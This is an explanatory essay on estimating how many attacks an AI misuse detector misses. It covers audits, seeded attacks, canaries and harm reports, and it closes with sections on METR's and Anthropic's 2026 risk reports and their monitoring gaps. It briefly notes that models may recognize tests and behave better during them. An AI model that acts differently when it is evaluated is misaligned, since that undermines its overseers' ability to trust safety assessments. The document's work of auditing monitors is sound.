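A simple model of policing shows how the loop can escalate. Suppose a full patrol force would discover 20 crimes a day in district A or 10 in district B. The police start by dividing patrols equally, then assign each day's patrols in proportion to the previous day's discoveries. On the first day they find 10 crimes in A and 5 in B, so on the second day they send two thirds of the patrols to A. This matches A's share of the crime, but A's share of the patrols keeps rising, to 80% on the third day and 89% on the fourth, and approaches 100%.

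Crimes that residents report can slow this down. If residents report another 20 crimes a day in A and 10 in B regardless of where the police patrol, A's share of the patrols settles at about 73%. This is still more than its two-thirds share of the reported crimes, because the data also include the crimes police discover. Dividing each district's discoveries by its share of the patrols would fix the bias, but only while both districts still get some patrols.

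### Evidence from loans

Lenders have a similar problem because they learn whether applicants repay only if they approve the loans. Methods that try to use the rejected applications anyway are known as reject inference. Most studies test these methods on approved loans, which have the same bias as the training data. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) had a better test set of 1,967 applications in Spain that Monedo, an online lender, had approved at random, including some that it would normally have rejected.

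In that random group, 66% of borrowers fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of those Monedo approved in the usual way. Kozodoi and colleagues trained models on 39,579 ordinary approvals, with or without 18,047 rejections, and tested them on the random group.

| Treatment of rejected applicants in training | AUC | Bad loans among those the model would approve |
|---|---|---|
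| Label them all bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Leave them out | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Heckman's correction, two-step version | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Leave them out and reweight the approved applicants | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Label only selected ones, using a separate model | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Labeling every rejected applicant bad did much worse than leaving those applicants out. It is like labeling every unflagged request harmless, since both treat the old decision as the truth. The comparison isn't exact, because many rejected applicants would presumably have repaid, while almost all unflagged requests are harmless. In attack detection, the damage would come from false labels concentrated on a few kinds of attack.

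Kozodoi and colleagues' own method performed best in the table. It excludes the rejected applicants who least resemble approved ones, because a model trained on approvals can't label them reliably, and those nearly identical to approved applicants, because they would add little. An attack detector most needs labels for the requests that least resemble the attacks it has already caught, and this method excludes them.

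Selective labels distorted the tests even more than the training. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, testing a model on past approvals gave a bad rate of 1.4% for the loans it approved, when the true rate was 21%. On Monedo's data, testing on approvals alone gave an AUC that was off by about 0.12, and reweighting didn't help. Filling in the missing outcomes with probabilities based on earlier scores reduced the error to about 0.01.

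That last method resembles the one by Dervovic and Cashmore, and it suits loans better than attack detection because bad loans are common.

People sometimes mistake the loop's own output for evidence that it works. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of loans to small businesses in Malaysia, used a model built on approved applicants to score 264 rejected ones. The model rated none of them low-risk, and the paper concludes that the rejections reflected genuine credit risk. But the rejected applicants never got loans, so there were no repayments to check. The result shows that the model agrees with the earlier decisions, as one would expect if both rely on similar information. An operator who runs a new detector over old unflagged traffic and finds few attacks likewise learns little about how many were missed.

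### Evidence from card fraud and AI safety

Card companies can partly avoid training only on flagged cases because cardholders report many of the frauds the model misses. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) studied a system in which investigators check a small number of alerts and most other labels arrive later. They found that alerts were more precise when they trained one model on the investigators' labels and another on the delayed labels, then combined the scores, than when they trained a single model on all the labels.

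Their later paper, *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, tests a learning strategy for the same conditions on more than 75 million transactions over three years. Investigators' labels are recent but cover only transactions the last model flagged as risky, while the delayed labels cover the rest.

Delay alone is a milder problem than selection. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) notes that if neither the delay nor the choice of which cases get labeled depends on the model or on the true answer, performance estimates are out of date but not otherwise biased. Card disputes don't fully meet that condition, because cardholders overlook some frauds more easily than others.

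Even with those disputes, a company can create false labels by treating every blocked payment as fraud. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) simulated this over several rounds of retraining, counting earlier models' false alarms as fraud both in training and when setting the threshold. Measured against those labels, the models wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate cases, but the true rate was much higher. The attack detector has the reverse problem, because its false labels hide missed attacks.

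For AI safety classifiers, the closest evidence comes from using a classifier's verdicts to train a different model. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) examines the common precaution of keeping only the training examples that a guard model classifies as safe. The guard model Llama Guard 3 missed 18% of the harmful examples in one dataset, so those examples stayed in the training data. The resulting model scored 56% on a safety test, compared with 79% when a different guard model, Granite Guardian, screened the data.

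This shows that a classifier's misses can do harm when used as training data, but it covers only one round, and the classifier didn't retrain on its own verdicts. A detector that repeatedly retrains on its own verdicts could do better or worse, depending on its threshold and whether it also gets labels from elsewhere.

### Reviewing a random stream

Regularly reviewing a small random sample of unflagged requests gives every kind of request some chance of being labeled. These samples will rarely include an attack to train on, so their main use in training is to provide harmless examples that somebody has checked.

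Suppose the operator trains only on the 1,000 reviewed flags and the 10,000 random requests. This removes the 162 false labels, because reviewers would correctly label any attack in the sample. The training data also includes thousands of ordinary requests, so the new model should produce far fewer false alarms than one trained only on flags. It may still flag harmless requests that are too unusual to appear in the sample.

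The stream can also reveal a kind of attack that the detector has stopped catching, though slowly. If the new version passes all 250 novel attacks each month, 10,000 reviews a month have a 22% chance of finding at least one in any given month and a 95% chance over a year. Over that year, the new version would miss about 1,050 novel attacks that the old one would have caught.

These reviews take time away from checking likely attacks. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a similar trade-off for fraud investigators, who can check only a fixed number of alerts a day. Checking the riskiest payments catches the most fraud immediately, while checking others may improve the model.

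### Why weighting can't replace missing labels

Inverse-probability weighting, which Stripe uses for released payments, can also correct training data. If the detector flags 35% of the requests that look like novel attacks, each of the 88 caught attacks counts as 1 / 0.35, or about 2.86, which gives about the correct total of 250.

The calculation assumes that flagged and unflagged requests of the same kind are equally likely to be attacks. Suppose 250 harmless requests look similar to the 250 attacks, and the detector flags none of them. Only 88 of these 500 requests get a flag, so each caught attack counts as 5.7 and the estimated total is 500 attacks, twice the true number. The assumption fails because the detector correctly flagged only attacks.

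Weighting fails when requests have no chance of being labeled, because there are no labeled examples to multiply. With a fixed threshold, each request's chance of being labeled is either 1 or 0. Every labeled request then has a weight of 1, so weighting doesn't change the data and recall still appears to be 100%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that this situation is normal when experts make the decisions, because experts consistently rule out cases that seem obvious to them. They studied calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where staff choose which reports to investigate. If a model predicts that staff would investigate a report less than 5% of the time, their method treats the staff's decision as the true label, and it can then weight the remaining cases.

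In a test with partly artificial data, a model trained only on investigated cases did badly on reports that staff had confidently dismissed. The data was constructed so that these dismissals were correct. The problem showed up only when the test set included those reports, and adding the staff's decisions to the training data fixed it. On the real data, adding those decisions made no difference to overall performance, probably because staff rarely dismissed a report so predictably.

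This solution would be risky for an attack detector because it assumes that consistent decisions are correct, and the detector in the running example consistently passes some attacks. Using its most confident verdicts as labels would bring back the false labels. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave the case of experts who share a mistaken belief for future work.

### Using labels from other channels

An independent channel can supply labels for attacks that the detector would never flag. The second channel in the capture-recapture example finds half of all attacks, including about 81 of the 162 missed novel ones. Correcting those 81 labels raises the number of novel attacks labeled as attacks from 88 to 169 out of 250. Their score rises to 0.68, so the next version would flag the whole group. Correcting only 38 labels would have raised the score above 0.5.

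A channel with the same blind spot as the detector would not correct any of the detector's misses. Seeded attacks can help if somebody has thought of the attack method, and canary alerts can help if attackers target something a decoy can imitate.

Training on the attacks a channel finds also makes that channel less useful for measuring recall. The detector will learn to catch similar attacks, so its overlap with the channel will grow faster than its recall over all attacks. Capture-recapture would then underestimate the number of missed attacks.

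### Keeping measurement data out of training

The operator therefore needs to reserve some labels for measurement and never train on them. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, identifies the basic difficulty with selective labels as having to evaluate a new system on data collected under the old one. The reserved labels must therefore come from a source other than the old detector's flags, such as random audits, seeded attacks or an independent channel. Holding back a tenth of the reviewed flags would again give a recall of 100%, because that sample contains no attacks the old detector missed.

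In the running example, the operator could randomly assign half of the second channel's 500 attacks to training and half to measurement. If the channels are independent, the 250 attacks kept for measurement are enough to estimate recall to within about five percentage points. All requests from one campaign should go into the same half, because otherwise the detector could be trained on one request and tested on a near copy, which would inflate the recall estimate.

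The operator should also keep the reserved attacks from entering the training data as harmless requests. If the detector misses them and the operator labels all unflagged requests harmless, the next version will learn to pass the attacks used to test it, and measured recall will be too low.

Data used to choose a threshold or the best of several versions also can't give an unbiased estimate of the chosen detector's recall. Suppose the operator tests 20 versions that all have a true recall of 0.80, each on its own set of 250 attacks. By chance alone, the highest measured recall would average about 0.85. Testing them all on the same 250 attacks would probably reduce this error but not eliminate it. The operator can avoid it by choosing a version with one set of attacks and measuring its recall with another.

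Measurement sets also go out of date as attackers change their methods, so the operator must keep collecting new labels. The operator can add older attacks to the training data once they are no longer needed for measurement.

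## Combining the estimates into one range

An operator who uses several of these methods will get several estimates for the same month. The table compares the methods, except for the release of blocked cases, which measures false alarms and gives recall only when combined with another method.

| Method | What it needs | Attacks it can reach | Usual error | Main cost | Assumption that needs outside evidence |
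|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Reviewers | Any in the covered traffic that reviewers recognize | Recall too high, because small samples usually contain no missed attacks | About 150,000 reviews to show a recall of 0.8 | Reviewers recognize the attacks they read |
| Targeted audit | Reviewers and a signal of suspicion | Mostly those the signal picks out | Recall too high, because confident misses rarely turn up | About 10,000 reviews for a rough estimate | Few attacks are where reviewers seldom look |
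| Capture-recapture | A second channel | Those that at least one channel can find | Recall too high, because both channels miss the same attacks | Running the channel and matching records | The channels are independent |
| Seeding | Known attacks | Kinds that somebody has thought of | Recall too high, because seeds are easier to catch than real attacks | Writing about 250 realistic attacks | The detector catches seeds and real attacks equally often |
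| Canary tokens | Decoys and test attacks | Those that go near a decoy | Recall too high, because real attackers touch fewer decoys than testers do | About 860 test attacks to measure the touch probability well | Real attackers touch decoys as often as testers |
| Harm reports | Victims who complain | Those that do noticeable damage | Recall too high, because victims report less often than the operator assumes and some reports come late | Little for the operator, but somebody has been harmed | Victims of missed attacks report as often as assumed |

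All six methods usually overestimate recall, so using more of them doesn't make the errors cancel out. They can also underestimate it, for instance when harmless activity sets off a canary.

### Finds, limits and estimates

Suppose the operator in the running example used every method in the same month. Some of the results are missed attacks that the methods actually found: 100 from the second channel, 15 from the audit near the threshold, 20 from the canaries and 6 from the victims. These add up to 141, but some attacks turned up more than once. If the methods find attacks independently, about 119 are different attacks. Recall is therefore at most 800 / 919, or 0.87. This ceiling depends only on the reviewers' verdicts and on matching the records correctly.

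In the random audit, reviewers read 10,000 unflagged requests and found no attacks, so the detector missed at most about 3,000 attacks and its recall is at least 0.21.

The point estimates fall between these limits. Capture-recapture, canaries and harm reports each give 200 missed attacks, and the seeds give a recall of 0.80 when weighted by the true mix of attacks. They agree this closely only because the example uses the correct odds ratio, touch probability, reporting probability and mix, none of which a real operator would know.

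### Why averaging goes wrong

Suppose half the 200 missed attacks are break-ins and half are requests for harmful text, which decoys cannot detect. The canaries give an estimate of 100 missed break-ins, and seeded requests for harmful text give an estimate of 100 missed requests. Because the two estimates cover different attacks, adding them gives the correct total of 200 missed attacks and a recall of 0.80. Averaging them would give 100 missed attacks and overstate recall at 0.89.

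Averaging can also fail when the methods are supposed to measure the same attacks. Statisticians often weight each estimate by the inverse of its variance, so that precise estimates count for more. In the version of the example where both channels miss the novel attacks, capture-recapture gives 42 missed attacks with a standard deviation of about 5.5. The standard deviation is about 45 for the canary estimate and 82 for the harm reports. The capture-recapture estimate is wrong, but its small standard deviation gives it nearly all the weight, so the two better estimates barely change the result. The weighted average is about 45 missed attacks, for a recall of 0.95.

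### Varying the assumptions together

The operator can give each uncertain assumption a plausible range and find which totals remain possible, rather than averaging the estimates. The table uses an odds ratio from 1 to 5, a touch probability from 0.05 to 0.20 and a reporting probability from 1% to 10%. Its ranges also allow for random variation at the 95% level.

| Method | Result | Assumption varied | Missed attacks | Recall |
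|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-recapture | 400 of the second channel's 500 finds have flags | Odds ratio, 1 to 5 | 169 to 728 | 0.52 to 0.83 |
| Canary tokens | 20 alerts with no flag | Touch probability, 0.05 to 0.20 | 61 to 618 | 0.56 to 0.93 |
| Harm reports | 6 reports with no flag | Reporting probability, 1% to 10% | 22 to 1,306 | 0.38 to 0.97 |

If all three ranges are right, the true number of missed attacks is in all of them, so it is between 169 and 618. Recall is then between 0.56 and 0.83.

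It may be too much to assume that every range is correct. If at most one is wrong, the true number of missed attacks is still in at least two of them, so it could be anywhere from 61 to 728. The operator has already found 119 missed attacks, so the range becomes 119 to 728, which gives a recall between 0.52 and 0.87. Allowing for one bad assumption widens the range surprisingly little here.

Tightening only one assumption doesn't narrow the range much. If the operator could defend an odds ratio of at most 2, the lower end would rise only from 0.52 to 0.56, because the other two methods together still allow 618 missed attacks. If the operator also narrowed the touch probability to between 0.08 and 0.12, the lower end would rise to 0.67.

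The combined range doesn't account for attacks that all three methods miss. Suppose the service also received 1,000 requests for harmful text that the detector passed, the second channel didn't recognize and no victim saw. The detector's recall would then be 800 / 2,000, or 0.40, which is outside the combined range. A random audit of 10,000 requests could reveal the problem, but it would find nothing about 30% of the time. The operator should therefore report both the combined range and the audit's floor of 0.21.

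### What disagreement reveals

When two methods disagree by more than chance can explain, at least one assumption is wrong, and the direction of the disagreement suggests which.

| Results | Likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| High recall on seeds, but many harm reports with no flag | Real attacks are of kinds that nobody seeded, or they arrive by a route the detector doesn't cover | Whether the detector scanned the reported requests |
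| High recall from capture-recapture, but many canary alerts with no flag | The two channels share a blind spot | Whether the second channel found the attacks behind the alerts |
| Fewer canary alerts, but as many harm reports as before | Attackers have learned to recognize the decoys | Whether new decoys in new places get more alerts |
| Low recall on seeds, but few harm reports | The seeds are harder to catch than real attacks, or victims don't notice the damage | How often victims report attacks that the detector flagged but didn't stop |

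Suppose the operator seeds only familiar attacks and the detector catches 95% of them. With 800 real attacks caught, that implies about 42 missed. If victims report 3% of missed attacks, the operator should get one or two harm reports, but it gets six. The chance of six or more is about 1 in 500. Either victims report about 14% of missed attacks, or the seeded attacks don't represent the real ones.

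Reading the six reports would probably show why the two results differ. If the detector never scanned the reported requests, the problem is coverage. In the running example, it scanned all of them, and about five of the six would use the novel method. The operator should seed test attacks that use that method and publish a separate recall figure for it, since averaging the two results would hide this finding.

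A single find in a random audit isn't a good reason to throw out the other estimates, because the audit would still find at least one attack 18% of the time if the detector had missed only 200. The attack itself is worth studying closely, because the audit could find it without anyone suspecting it first.

### What to report

A reader can't interpret "recall is 80%" without knowing which attacks the figure covers and how the operator got it. For the running example, a useful report would contain the following.

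| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition of an attack | Any request that attempts misuse, whether or not it would have worked, with each request counted once |
| Definition of a flag | A mark from the detector that leads a reviewer to read the request |
| Coverage | All 10 million requests |
| Period | One calendar month, with no changes to the detector |
| Recall on familiar attacks | 0.95 on seeds (0.91 to 0.97) |
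| Recall on novel attacks | 0.35 on seeds (0.28 to 0.42) |
| Missed attacks found | 119, so overall recall is at most 0.87 |
| Overall range | 0.52 to 0.87 |
| Assumptions behind the range | An odds ratio from 1 to 5, a touch probability from 0.05 to 0.20 and a reporting probability from 1% to 10%, with at most one of the three resulting ranges wrong |
| Floor from the random audit | 0.21 |
| Next measurement | In three months, when the late harm reports are in, or sooner if the detector changes |

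AI developers and their evaluators already publish parts of this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, begins with its assessment window, February 16 to March 16, and a statement about redactions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has sections on its coverage dates, on how the company evaluated its monitoring and on the limitations of its assessment, including that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

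Coverage has to be estimated separately, and the estimate can be uncertain. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports METR's estimate that between 75% and 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or models at least as strong was eligible for monitoring. If a monitor caught 80% of the attacks in the eligible traffic, and attacks were equally common in the rest, overall recall would be between 0.60 and 0.75.

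Mistakes about coverage can also change a published conclusion. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic retroactively worsened its rating for one category of chemical and biological risk after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. This was apparently the gap that affected its contractor platforms. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, lists among the same risk report's notable admissions an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

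Anthropic's search for unauthorized access shows why each kind of incident needs its own figure. Anthropic says that all four incidents the search found again had occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. They are therefore evidence about recall on only one kind of incident.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The August risk report concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low. In October, METR published an outside review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the conclusion was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

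How much a clean test result lowers the estimated risk depends on recall, which here means the chance that the tests would reveal a serious problem if there were one. Suppose two companies' models each have a 10% chance beforehand of having a serious problem, and neither company's tests find one. If the first company's tests would reveal such a problem 90% of the time, the chance for its models falls to about 1%. If the second company's tests would reveal it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 8%, even though the two companies could publish identical test results.

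METR (2026) had a similar disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report in March, over how sensitive the alignment assessment was. Models that recognize a test may behave better during it, which is the same problem as airport screeners who recognize the tester.

The October review had limits too. Jurkovic and colleagues call it "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, though it made no redactions. Examples found only in the internal version led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read only the public version would probably have overestimated how much the monitoring catches.

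### Which claims could be proved wrong

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that a successful attack shows that a computer system is insecure, but no observation shows that it is secure, because the attack may not have happened yet. Herley had used a six-letter password at a large online retailer for 15 years without incident. This doesn't disprove the claim that someone will guess it, and neither would another 15 years, because the claim has no deadline.

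Nobody can observe that a system is secure, so nobody can refute a claim that some measure is necessary for security. Refuting it would require finding a system that is secure without the measure. New attacks can therefore always justify adding a defense, but no evidence can justify removing one.

A claim that a measure improves security should state in advance the conditions under which the measure would make a visible difference. Otherwise, if users with and without the measure have the same outcomes, its supporters can say that it is a backup, like lifeboats on a ship that never sank, that attackers chose an easier route, or that attacks were too rare for a difference to show. In Herley's example of a rare attack, one user in a million is affected each year, and a test might require observing millions of users for several years.

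Claims about recall vary in the same way.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The detector catches every attack | One confirmed missed attack |
| The detector performs well against sophisticated attackers | Nothing definite, because the claim doesn't define "well" or "sophisticated" |
| The service would not be secure without the detector | Nothing, because nobody can observe that the service is secure without it |
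| Recall last month was at least 0.52 | Three attacks in a new random audit of 10,000 unflagged requests, or more than 738 confirmed missed attacks |
| Recall on new seeds of the familiar kind will be at least 0.90 next month | 172 or fewer catches out of 200 |

If either of the last two claims were true, the audit or seed result in its row would occur less than 5% of the time.

Recall over a past month is easier to test than security in general, because last month's requests are a fixed set, while Herley's argument is about what might still happen. Reviewers could in principle read all 9,999,000 unflagged requests and count the attacks, and a random sample lets them estimate that count with less reading. This works only for attacks that reviewers can recognize. Herley similarly assumes that people recognize a bad outcome when it occurs.

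*Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as the philosopher Karl Popper suggested for scientific theories. Each newly found missed attack is a counterexample to any claim of perfect recall, and enough of them will lower the published ceiling on recall. The operator should then update the figure, even if the next measurement isn't due.

Stating the test in advance also gives the operator a way to drop a channel that isn't useful. The operator might decide to shut down the second channel if, over three months, it finds fewer than ten real attacks that the detector missed and catches fewer than ten of 100 seeds known to get past the detector. The test includes seeds because the channel could also find few real attacks if few occurred.
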